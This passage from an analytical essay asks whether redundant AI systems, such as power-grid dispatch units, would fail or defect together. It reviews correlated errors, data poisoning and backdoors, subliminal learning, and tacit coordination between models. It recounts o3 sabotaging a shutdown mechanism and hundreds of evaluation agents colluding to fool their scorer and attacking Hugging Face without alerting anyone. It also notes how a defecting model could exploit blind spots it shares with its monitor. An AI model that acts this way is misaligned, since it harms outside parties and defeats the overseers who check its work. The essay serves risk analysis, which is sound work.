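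P(both fail) = (mean failure rate)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Real problems almost never have equally difficult inputs, so we should expect separately written programs to fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams worked in perfect isolation.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and make each version fail half the time, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 200. If these failures were independent, both versions would fail on one input in 40,000. In fact both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is one input in 400, or 100 times as often.

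Adding more versions would also help less than expected. If the system fails only when every version fails, each added version halves the risk, whereas it would make the risk 200 times smaller if failures were independent. With majority voting, adding versions does not help in this example. Each version has a 50% chance of being wrong on a hard input, so the majority does too, whether there are three versions or 101. If each version failed on hard inputs 60% of the time, adding more would make the vote worse.

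These figures are for inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who knows which inputs are hard will send only those, raising the rate at which both versions fail from one in 400 to one in four without changing either program. In a power grid, the hard inputs might be rare combinations of weather and broken equipment, which an attacker could imitate with false sensor readings.

### Different methods

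Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if managers make the teams work differently, for example by assigning them different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and the formula becomes

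P(both fail) = (mean failure rate of A) × (mean failure rate of B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that programs written by method A fail half the time on 1% of inputs, programs written by method B fail half the time on a different 1%, and neither kind fails on anything else. Each version then fails on one input in 200, but the two never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

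Nobody has shown how to achieve this reliably. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 versions and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe the second case as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. A more modest result is easier to rely on. If two methods are equally good and have different weaknesses, a pair of programs that uses both should fail together less often than a pair that uses only one. If the second method is much worse, though, it may be better to use the first for both programs.

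Aircraft makers have made different choices about software diversity. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited conversations between software and system engineers, which help to catch mistakes in the specification. A mistake in a shared specification will carry over into every team's software.

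Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Trains can wait at a red signal while somebody finds out which program is wrong. Grid operators have no equally safe way to stop, because cutting off the supply is the failure they are trying to prevent. They need their programs to produce a correct answer, which takes more than detecting that one of them is wrong.

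### Shared flaws in operating systems

Students' programming mistakes differ from the security flaws that attackers use. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined security flaws recorded in the US government's National Vulnerability Database from 1994 to 2011, and counted how many affected more than one of 11 operating systems. Removing doubtful entries left 2,270 flaws. The table gives results for some pairs of operating systems.

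| First system | Second system | Flaws in first | Flaws in second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 | Windows 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| OpenSolaris | Solaris | 31 | 426 | 27 |
| Debian | Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD | FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Red Hat | Windows 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 |
| Debian | Windows 2008 | 213 | 334 | 0 |

Systems with a common ancestor share many flaws because they share code. More than four in five of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003. Debian and Red Hat come from different organisations, but both are versions of Linux, and nearly a third of Debian's flaws were also in Red Hat. A buyer who chose those two for vendor diversity would have got less protection than one who chose Debian and Windows. The zero in the last row makes that pair look a little safer than it should, since Windows 2008 had been on sale for only about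 four of the 18 years.

For servers with no unnecessary programs and no local users, Garcia and colleagues found only seven flaws that affected four or more of the 11 operating systems. One affected six systems, from both the Windows and BSD families. It was in the software that handles TCP, a basic Internet protocol, and it let an attacker put a machine out of service. Schneier had noted that computers need common protocols to communicate, so some overlap of this kind is hard to avoid.

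The numbers are encouraging, but they come from flaws that somebody found and reported, so they are weaker evidence about flaws that only an attacker knows. Garcia and colleagues also cite a study of a smaller database, in which Rajnovic found that 21% of 2,356 flaws affected more than one vendor. That study covered all kinds of software, which may explain part of the difference.

### Making copies differ automatically

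Companies can also get some diversity without paying for a second system. In address space randomisation, a computer puts the parts of a program at different places in memory each time the program starts. Many attacks work by making a program jump to a particular place in memory. If the attacker has to guess the place, most guesses are wrong and crash the program. An attack that would have worked on a million identical machines then works only on the few where the guess is right.

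Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would build this kind of diversity into Windows Vista. *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (Naraine, 2006) reports that Geer regarded the company's change of direction as "total vindication". The specialists at the Air Force workshop also thought the technique promising, and one of them reported that an attack typically stopped after two to four instructions. But they noted that the protection is probabilistic, that researchers had already defeated some versions of it, and that a computer's crash records may reveal the secret layout to the attacker.

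The technique also turns a break-in into a crash. This suits a bank that wants to protect its customers' data, since a crashed program can't leak anything, but it serves a grid company poorly if the attacker wanted to stop the dispatch units.

Even small accidental differences can help against ordinary faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept running in 82% of the cases where a software fault would otherwise have stopped the system, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state.

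Randomisation is unlikely to help against defection. It changes where a program sits in memory but not what the program does, which is why companies can apply it without rewriting the program. An AI model that intends to black out the region would still intend to do so after its location in memory changed.

### When flaws are cheap to find

The high price of writing a program several times was a major obstacle to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with producing many versions from one specification. This weakens Aucsmith's objection, though maintaining the versions still costs money. Lower costs don't make the versions independent. If one AI model writes them all, they may contain the same mistakes, and a disloyal model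 could put the same hidden flaw in each.

Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws, and diversity has always relied partly on that search being slow. Garcia and colleagues describe a system of four computers that vote, which still works if an attacker controls one of them. If all four run the same operating system, the attacker needs one unknown flaw to defeat the system. If they run four operating systems with no flaws in common, the attacker needs two, and somebody may find and repair the first during the search for the second.

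The benefit disappears if the attacker can find flaws quickly. The table assumes the attacker has a fixed chance of finding a usable flaw in each operating system before the defenders repair it, and success with one doesn't affect the chance with another.

| Chance of finding a flaw in one system | Four identical computers: all lost | Four different computers: two or more lost | Four different computers: all lost |
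|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 25% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.6% | 66% |

Against a weak attacker, diversity halves the risk that the vote fails. Once the attacker's chance of compromising each system passes about 23%, the diverse group is more likely to lose the vote than the identical one, because the attacker has four targets and needs only two. Diversity still makes it less likely that the attacker compromises all four, so it helps against stronger attackers too when one surviving computer is enough, for instance to restart the others.

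Defenders can run the same searches and fix the flaws they find, which lowers the attacker's chances. How much this helps depends on how fast they install the fixes, and Geer and colleagues noted that operators of critical infrastructure have good reasons to be slow.

A dispatch unit that defects already has permission to operate the switches, so it would need to exploit a software flaw only to take over units that are still loyal. Running the units on different operating systems would make those takeovers harder, as long as the loyal units use a model that has not defected too.

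## How independent AI models from different developers are

An organisation that wants unrelated models will probably start by buying from several companies. The US Department of Defense adopted this policy in 2026, after falling out with the only company that supplied advanced AI models to its classified systems.

### The Pentagon's change of policy

The supplier was Anthropic, an American AI company whose model Claude the military used to analyse intelligence. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed any lawful use, and in February 2026 it declared the company a supply chain risk.

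In May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. The Pentagon had just signed agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to avoid "AI vendor lock".

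The Pentagon took more than seven months to leave Anthropic. Michael explained that integrating a model into a classified system is a lot of work, so the department couldn't simply turn on another one. In September, he told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

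Having several vendors protects the Pentagon if one of them refuses a contract, raises its prices or has an outage. Michael thought relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. Each of these problems affects one vendor at a time. The policy does much less about a flaw that every vendor's model has, or about models that defect together.

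Even against ordinary failures, the protection depends on how the Pentagon uses the models. Michael told reporters that each suits different missions, and Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, expected different ones to handle coding, supply chains and targeting. If each job goes to whichever model does it best, each job still depends on one model, even though the department has several vendors. A second model helps in an emergency only if engineers have already connected it and tested it on the same job.

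The eight vendors also don't necessarily supply eight separate model lineages. Oracle took part as a cloud company, which runs other developers' models in its data centres, and Waldron said the Pentagon wanted four model providers. If two unrelated models run in one cloud company's data centres, an outage there could stop both, and an intruder with administrator access might be able to alter both.

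### Two vendors, one lineage

Buyers can't always tell how many lineages they have. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and sell the result under a new name. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen warned that models derived from such a model keep its training and behaviour with no disclosure of their origin, and that tracing them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

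Cursor, a tool for writing software, is the clearest case of different developers' models sharing a lineage. Its maker, Anysphere, built Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A customer who checked Composer 2's work with Moonshot's own model would have been using two models of the same lineage, even though the vendors were in different countries.

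Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was part of a larger system might take up to six months. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models. A grid company that counted its AI suppliers by their invoices could likewise miss that several suppliers' systems were built on the same model.

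The committees were mainly worried about Chinese influence, but two American companies that adapted the same American model would also be selling one lineage.

A developer that builds on another developer's base model may find it hard to train away what that model learned. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* examined China-linked models from ten companies and found that developers who built on Chinese base models struggled to remove the official guidance of opinion embedded in them. This shows that a disposition can survive a change of developer, though a political slant is much simpler than a plan to defect.

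Models can also be related without having the same base. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. In September 2026, three US security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. Moonshot may have run a covert platform for this purpose, according to a White House official whose statement appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). If the allegation is true, Composer 2 is related to American models as well as Chinese ones.

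Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees' chairmen want both a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which would list a product's components. These would help buyers recognise when products are built on the same base model. Distillation would be harder to record, partly because the public web now contains a lot of AI-written text, and a developer may train on it without knowing which model wrote it.

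### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers can also look for similarities in how models behave. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Good models often agree because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

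In one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong choices, 71 models were tested. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guesses among the wrong choices. In a second set, where most questions had nine wrong choices, the 349 models tested matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

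Models matched more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were more accurate. On the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies matched about 60% of the time. The regression that Kim and colleagues report implies about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. A grid company would want the most accurate models available for its dispatch units, but those might also be the most alike. The models in the study are now old, though, and answering exam questions is very different from running a grid.

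A very high match can suggest a common origin. When two Meta models, one based on the other, both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on the same 3,100 or so questions, about 22% of the set, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of them, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models.

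Shared mistakes also make models worse at checking one another. Kim and colleagues had one model judge the others by comparing their answers with its own. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), used a finer measure that adjusts for accuracy and compares the probabilities models give to each answer. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour models like themselves. The Gradient Institute advises overseers to treat unanimous agreement in an ambiguous or new situation as a possible warning sign.

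Dispatch depends on forecasts, which may also be correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If n forecasters have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts is about as good as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With three forecasters and r = 0.77, that is about 1.2 independent forecasts.

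However, the method exaggerates the similarity. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast. Two forecasters who always said 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared only a lack of knowledge about the outcomes.

Spiro suggests that models err alike because their developers use overlapping data, similar architectures and similar training from human feedback. Overlapping data is difficult to compensate for. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes mistakes caused by chance events during training from mistakes caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can reduce the mistakes caused by chance but does little about those caused by gaps.

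If a fraction p of all cases are of a certain kind, a random sample of n cases contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a rare type of grid fault accounts for one record in 1,000, and a developer trains a model on a random sample of 1,000 records. The chance that the sample doesn't include the fault is 37%. If three developers train on that same sample, the chance that none of their models was trained on the fault is still 37%. If each developer draws a separate random sample of 1,000 records, the chance falls to 5%. Real training sets are vastly larger, but even they may not include some very rare events.

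### What counts as too much agreement

Some of the measured similarity may exist only because some questions are harder than others, which is how Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately written programs fail together. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. Both get every question in the easier half right, and each is independently wrong on 40% of the harder half. Both are then wrong on 8% of all questions, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. Their errors look correlated if a researcher considers only accuracy, even though they are independent among questions of the same difficulty.

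Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this to the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct response increases with

(ability of the model × how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones) + easiness of the item

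The analysis treated every answer choice as a separate item, so an especially tempting wrong answer counts as a hard item. Once easiness could vary between items, much of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

A second experiment complicated this result. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer appeared correlated, although they probably had much in common. The correlation returned as the researchers added other companies' models. If every model in a study is alike, a mistake they all make looks like a hard question, and only a different kind of model can show that it was avoidable. Jo and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the low correlation in the first experiment meant that models are nearly independent or that even the whole collection is too uniform to reveal their similarity.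 They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

This dispute matters to someone asking whether developers have made their models too alike, but a grid company can largely ignore it. In the example above, both models are wrong at once 8% of the time whatever the reason, and an operator who expected 4% would have bought too little protection.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) goes further and defends monoculture itself, mainly in hiring. Critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that employers still have the same number of jobs to fill. If two firms each fill one job from three candidates, one candidate is left over whether the firms use one ranking or two. Without further information about the rankings, each candidate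 has a one-in-three chance of being left over either way.

The reply works because the number of people who lose is fixed, but in a power grid that number varies. Identical dispatch units are down no more often on average than independent ones, but they fail together, so they black out the region far more often.

Another of their points applies better to AI systems. Outcomes are easier to trace when they all come from one algorithm, so discrimination may be easier to find and correct. Similarly, a regulator could examine one dispatch model far more thoroughly than five. This helps against ordinary faults, but less against a model that behaves well whenever it expects a test.

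### Shared mistakes and shared aims

The studies of correlated errors all measure failures on tasks where models are supposed to give the right answer. Models trained on the same flawed data may make the same mistakes, but this is not evidence of whether any of them would defect. Defection is a choice, and it may require few mistakes. For example, a dispatch unit trying to cause the largest possible blackout has to predict the grid's behaviour correctly.

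The correlation between models' errors does not show whether their goals are correlated. Two employees with quite different weaknesses, for example, may both want their manager's job. Kim and colleagues offer a rough guide to the beta-factor model's β for mistakes, but a grid company would need separate evidence to estimate β for defection.

Correlated errors could still help a defecting model. If a dispatch model and the model supervising it share blind spots, the dispatch model can test false readings on itself and send the ones it would have accepted. Correlated errors are also weak evidence that the models' training overlapped, possibly enough to give them some of the same aims.

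### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Competing companies use many of the same methods to make their models behave well. Dung and Mai examined seven such methods and asked which of seven conditions might cause each to fail:

- Developers may be unwilling to pay for safety, in money or performance.
- AI abilities may grow too far or too suddenly.
- Models may learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
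- AI systems may collude.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Judging work may be about as hard as doing it.
- Models may draw dangerous lessons from their safety training, for instance by behaving well only in situations that resemble it.

The table gives the number of conditions that threaten each method, with a range where Dung and Mai were unsure or where their own table and text disagree.

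| Method | How it works | Conditions that threaten it | Vulnerable to early faking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | Yes |
| AI feedback | Another AI system rates outputs using written principles | 6 | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | Yes |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5–6 | No |
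| Representation engineering | Developers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1–3 | No |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the results | 2–4 | Unclear |

The first three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. The methods with the fewest weaknesses tend to be expensive or unproven. Dangerous generalisation threatens every method except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

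The reasoning about several methods protecting one model also applies to several models that each rely on the same method. If human feedback can't remove early deception, it may fail to do so at every company that depends on it. Two models could then both be disloyal even if their developers had never shared code or training documents. The models might still have different aims, because a method that fails to give models the right aims doesn't determine which wrong ones they have. Whether models with different aims would defect together is a separate question.

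Emergent misalignment could give models from different developers more similar aims. Dung and Mai cite research that traces it to "evil" personas that a model learns from its original training text. Models trained on much the same text may learn much the same personas, and similar later training might bring these out in several lineages. This is speculative, since a model that shows such a persona in an experiment is far from having a settled plan.

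### Poisoned public data

An attacker could also try to put the same hidden behaviour into several lineages by planting text where many developers will collect it. This technique, called data poisoning, can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, a model's size gives it little protection.

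The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiment only made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than sabotaging a grid. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment does not show how many would get past several companies' filters. But later safety training may not remove a backdoor that does get through. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard methods failed to remove one.

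If poisoned models ran all three dispatch units, the units could act at the same moment without communicating. The trigger might be a date or a phrase in a weather bulletin that every unit reads. Buying the units from different vendors would help only if at least one vendor had kept the poisoned documents out of its training data.

### Hidden traits and shared bases

Models can also pass on traits through data that appear unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

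The researchers repeated the experiment with a model they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. They removed from its lists any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, while copies trained on numbers from normal models did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different bases, and some mathematics helps to explain why. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, and further training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. To a good approximation, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between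 their outputs, its own weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this change by Δ shows how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any material, even lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from different weights, the same change may have a different effect, so the argument no longer applies.

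Later work found that the effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it to a few places in the text where teacher models with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those places out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. A developer who knew of the danger could therefore reduce it, but would have to treat innocent-looking data as suspect.

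These results suggest that a shared base is a more serious connection than distillation alone. Composer 2 started from Moonshot's weights, so it could have inherited a hidden trait directly. It would also be unusually likely to pick up hidden traits from any text that Moonshot's models wrote for its later training. If Moonshot distilled American models, its own model was less likely to pick up their hidden traits, because it probably started from different weights. Distillation could still have passed on any habit visible in the outputs, such as cutting corners to finish a task.

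## Whether separate AI systems would act together

Several AI models could be disloyal at once without acting as a group. To defect together, the region's three dispatch units would need a shared aim, a time to act, and enough confidence that the others would act too. Human conspirators settle these things in secret meetings. AI systems might have to coordinate without communicating, or they might find a way to communicate that nobody intended.

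A simple calculation shows why confidence matters. Suppose a unit gains G if the others join it, loses L if it acts alone and gets caught, and gains nothing by staying loyal. If it thinks the others will join with probability q, defecting pays when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means

q > L ÷ (G + L)

If getting caught is nine times as bad for the unit as success is good, the unit should wait until it is more than 90% sure that the others will act too.

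### Whether copies want the same thing

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses how the law should tell AI agents apart, gives reasons to doubt that copies of one model would share an aim, even though they have the same weights. A copy's goals may be indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Two copies that each want "me" to run the grid are rivals for the job, even though their goals are worded identically. An agent with settled goals may also consist of more than its weights. It may include its memory, for instance, and copies that have worked in different regions for six years would have different memories.

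There is little evidence on whether separate AI systems would act together. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the computer held the only copy of them, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models care about their copies as they care about themselves. But telling the models this also made the shutdown sound more final, which alone might explain the change.

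Models of different lineages have less reason to share an ultimate aim, but they may not need one to act together. Systems with different goals could all benefit from less supervision, just as wartime allies often agree on little except the enemy. They would still have to settle who controls what afterwards, and each might have to guard against the others turning on it next.

### Agreeing without talking

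The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by settling on a focal point, a choice that stands out enough for each to expect the other to pick it. Two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Dispatch units could choose a moment to defect in the same way.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. The study put 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number, to 16 models and 301 people. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group was told they would get a reward only if their answer matched an unseen partner's, and a third group only if the two answers differed. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

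| Partners | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

In the plain version, which gave no reason to agree, copies of the same model agreed more than four times as often as people did. Some of this agreement came from haste, because only the models in the other two groups were told to think thoroughly. When the researchers added this instruction to the plain version, agreement fell to 45% between copies and 26% between different models, both still well above the figure for people.

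The models also adjusted to the task. They answered with the number 1 only 5.8% of the time when they could choose any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. In their written reasoning, they often considered what the other player would find obvious. Different models matched less often than copies of the same model, so mixing lineages weakens this kind of coordination, but they still matched far more often than people did.

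These figures are for pairs, and a larger group is less likely to agree. If a model gives one answer with probability p₁, another with probability p₂ and so on, two copies agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, and three copies with probability p₁³ + p₂³ + …. A model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will match a copy of itself about 72% of the time, but ten copies will all give that answer about 20% of the time. Whether that protects a grid depends on how many units an attack needs.

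Operators can't easily remove the similarity by asking for variety. Copies that tried to differ still gave the same answer 27% of the time, and copies of one model, Gemma 3, matched about 92% of the time whatever the instructions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement in all three versions of the task, but models still coordinated better than people at the highest setting. A grid company that raised the temperature would also have to accept less predictable dispatch.

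Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found clearer limits in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They tested more than 20 models, partly on two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched or beat people but failed consistently where the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or subtle cultural cues. People coordinated clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where models tended to choose whatever was structurally central while people used a wider range of cues.

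More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. One OpenAI model wrote increasingly long justifications, then often used an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Systems that followed this rule would choose different options if they saw the list in different orders. But a simple prompt asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models' coordination to the human level or above, so some of these failures are easy to correct. Models from the same family also coordinated better than mixed groups.

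Aharon and colleagues also tried a game in which the players' interests partly conflict, as those of victorious rebels might. Two players each decide, without talking, who should get each of several disks on a board. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both get a penalty. When paired with recorded human choices, the larger of two OpenAI models played much like a strategy that gives each disk to the closer player, and it rarely contested a disk. So rivalry over the spoils might not prevent a deal between AI systems, at least where there is an obvious way to divide the spoils.

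### From naming a city to starting a revolt

Naming the same city is much easier than starting a revolt. The experimenters told the models that they were playing a coordination game and what would count as success. A dispatch unit would have to decide for itself that there was an opportunity to coordinate, and guess that the other units had decided the same. It would also have to choose both an action and a time.

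A wrong guess about a city carries no penalty, so L in the formula above is zero and any chance of matching is worth taking. For a unit that needs to be 90% sure, neither the 72% for copies nor the 52% for different models is enough. But these figures are averages over questions with many possible answers, and units might match more often when responding to a striking event. All the units would notice the war or natural disaster in Christiano's scenario, which would considerably narrow the choice of when to act.

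Copies of the same AI system may have another reason to be confident that they will act together. Ballestero and colleagues point out that two copies of a program with no randomness will always make the same choice when given the same input. A copy that decides to defect therefore has strong evidence that the others are deciding the same, provided they receive the same input. The models in the experiment made little use of this, since telling them that their partner was an identical copy improved their results by only about two percentage points. But those models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reason about their copies better.

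All of this assumes that the units can't communicate. If they can, they don't need to guess.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents found a way to communicate. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

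Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

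ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the specified way. An agent stuck on one of these noticed that it could leave messages in the package store where all the agents fetched software, and it asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

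The agents had different tasks but faced the same obstacle. They had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped data there would show how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning how the scorer worked, according to an AI system's classification of their reasoning, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting them.

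Early on July 11, one agent reported a breakthrough, and another reproduced it and posted the details. The share of agents then using the board who took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% of 533, and a total of about 700 agents joined. This resembles Christiano's account, in which a shock moves a group from one stable state to another. The breakthrough gave the agents a common time to act, and the board made them confident that others would join because each could see what the rest were doing. One agent noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

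Some agents volunteered to run experiments that helped the group but could ruin their own tasks, and other agents sometimes pressed them to go through with it. They often risked little, since many were nearly out of budget or believed their tasks were already lost.

The group was not especially well organised. The agents invented rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans, then sometimes ignored them. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. Near the end, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically without being told to. This addressed the problem of knowing whom to trust, which conspirators also face.

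Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues report one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another kept investigating Hugging Face's systems but would not delete or restart anything. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, a leading participant in the attack vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied.

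A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some thought it wasn't their task, some saw no way to reach anyone, and some reported the problem on the message board instead. This is evidence against Ngo's suggestion that AI systems would police one another. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the probability of them all staying silent would have been about six in a million. But nearly all were copies of one model, and they had no obvious way to raise an alarm.

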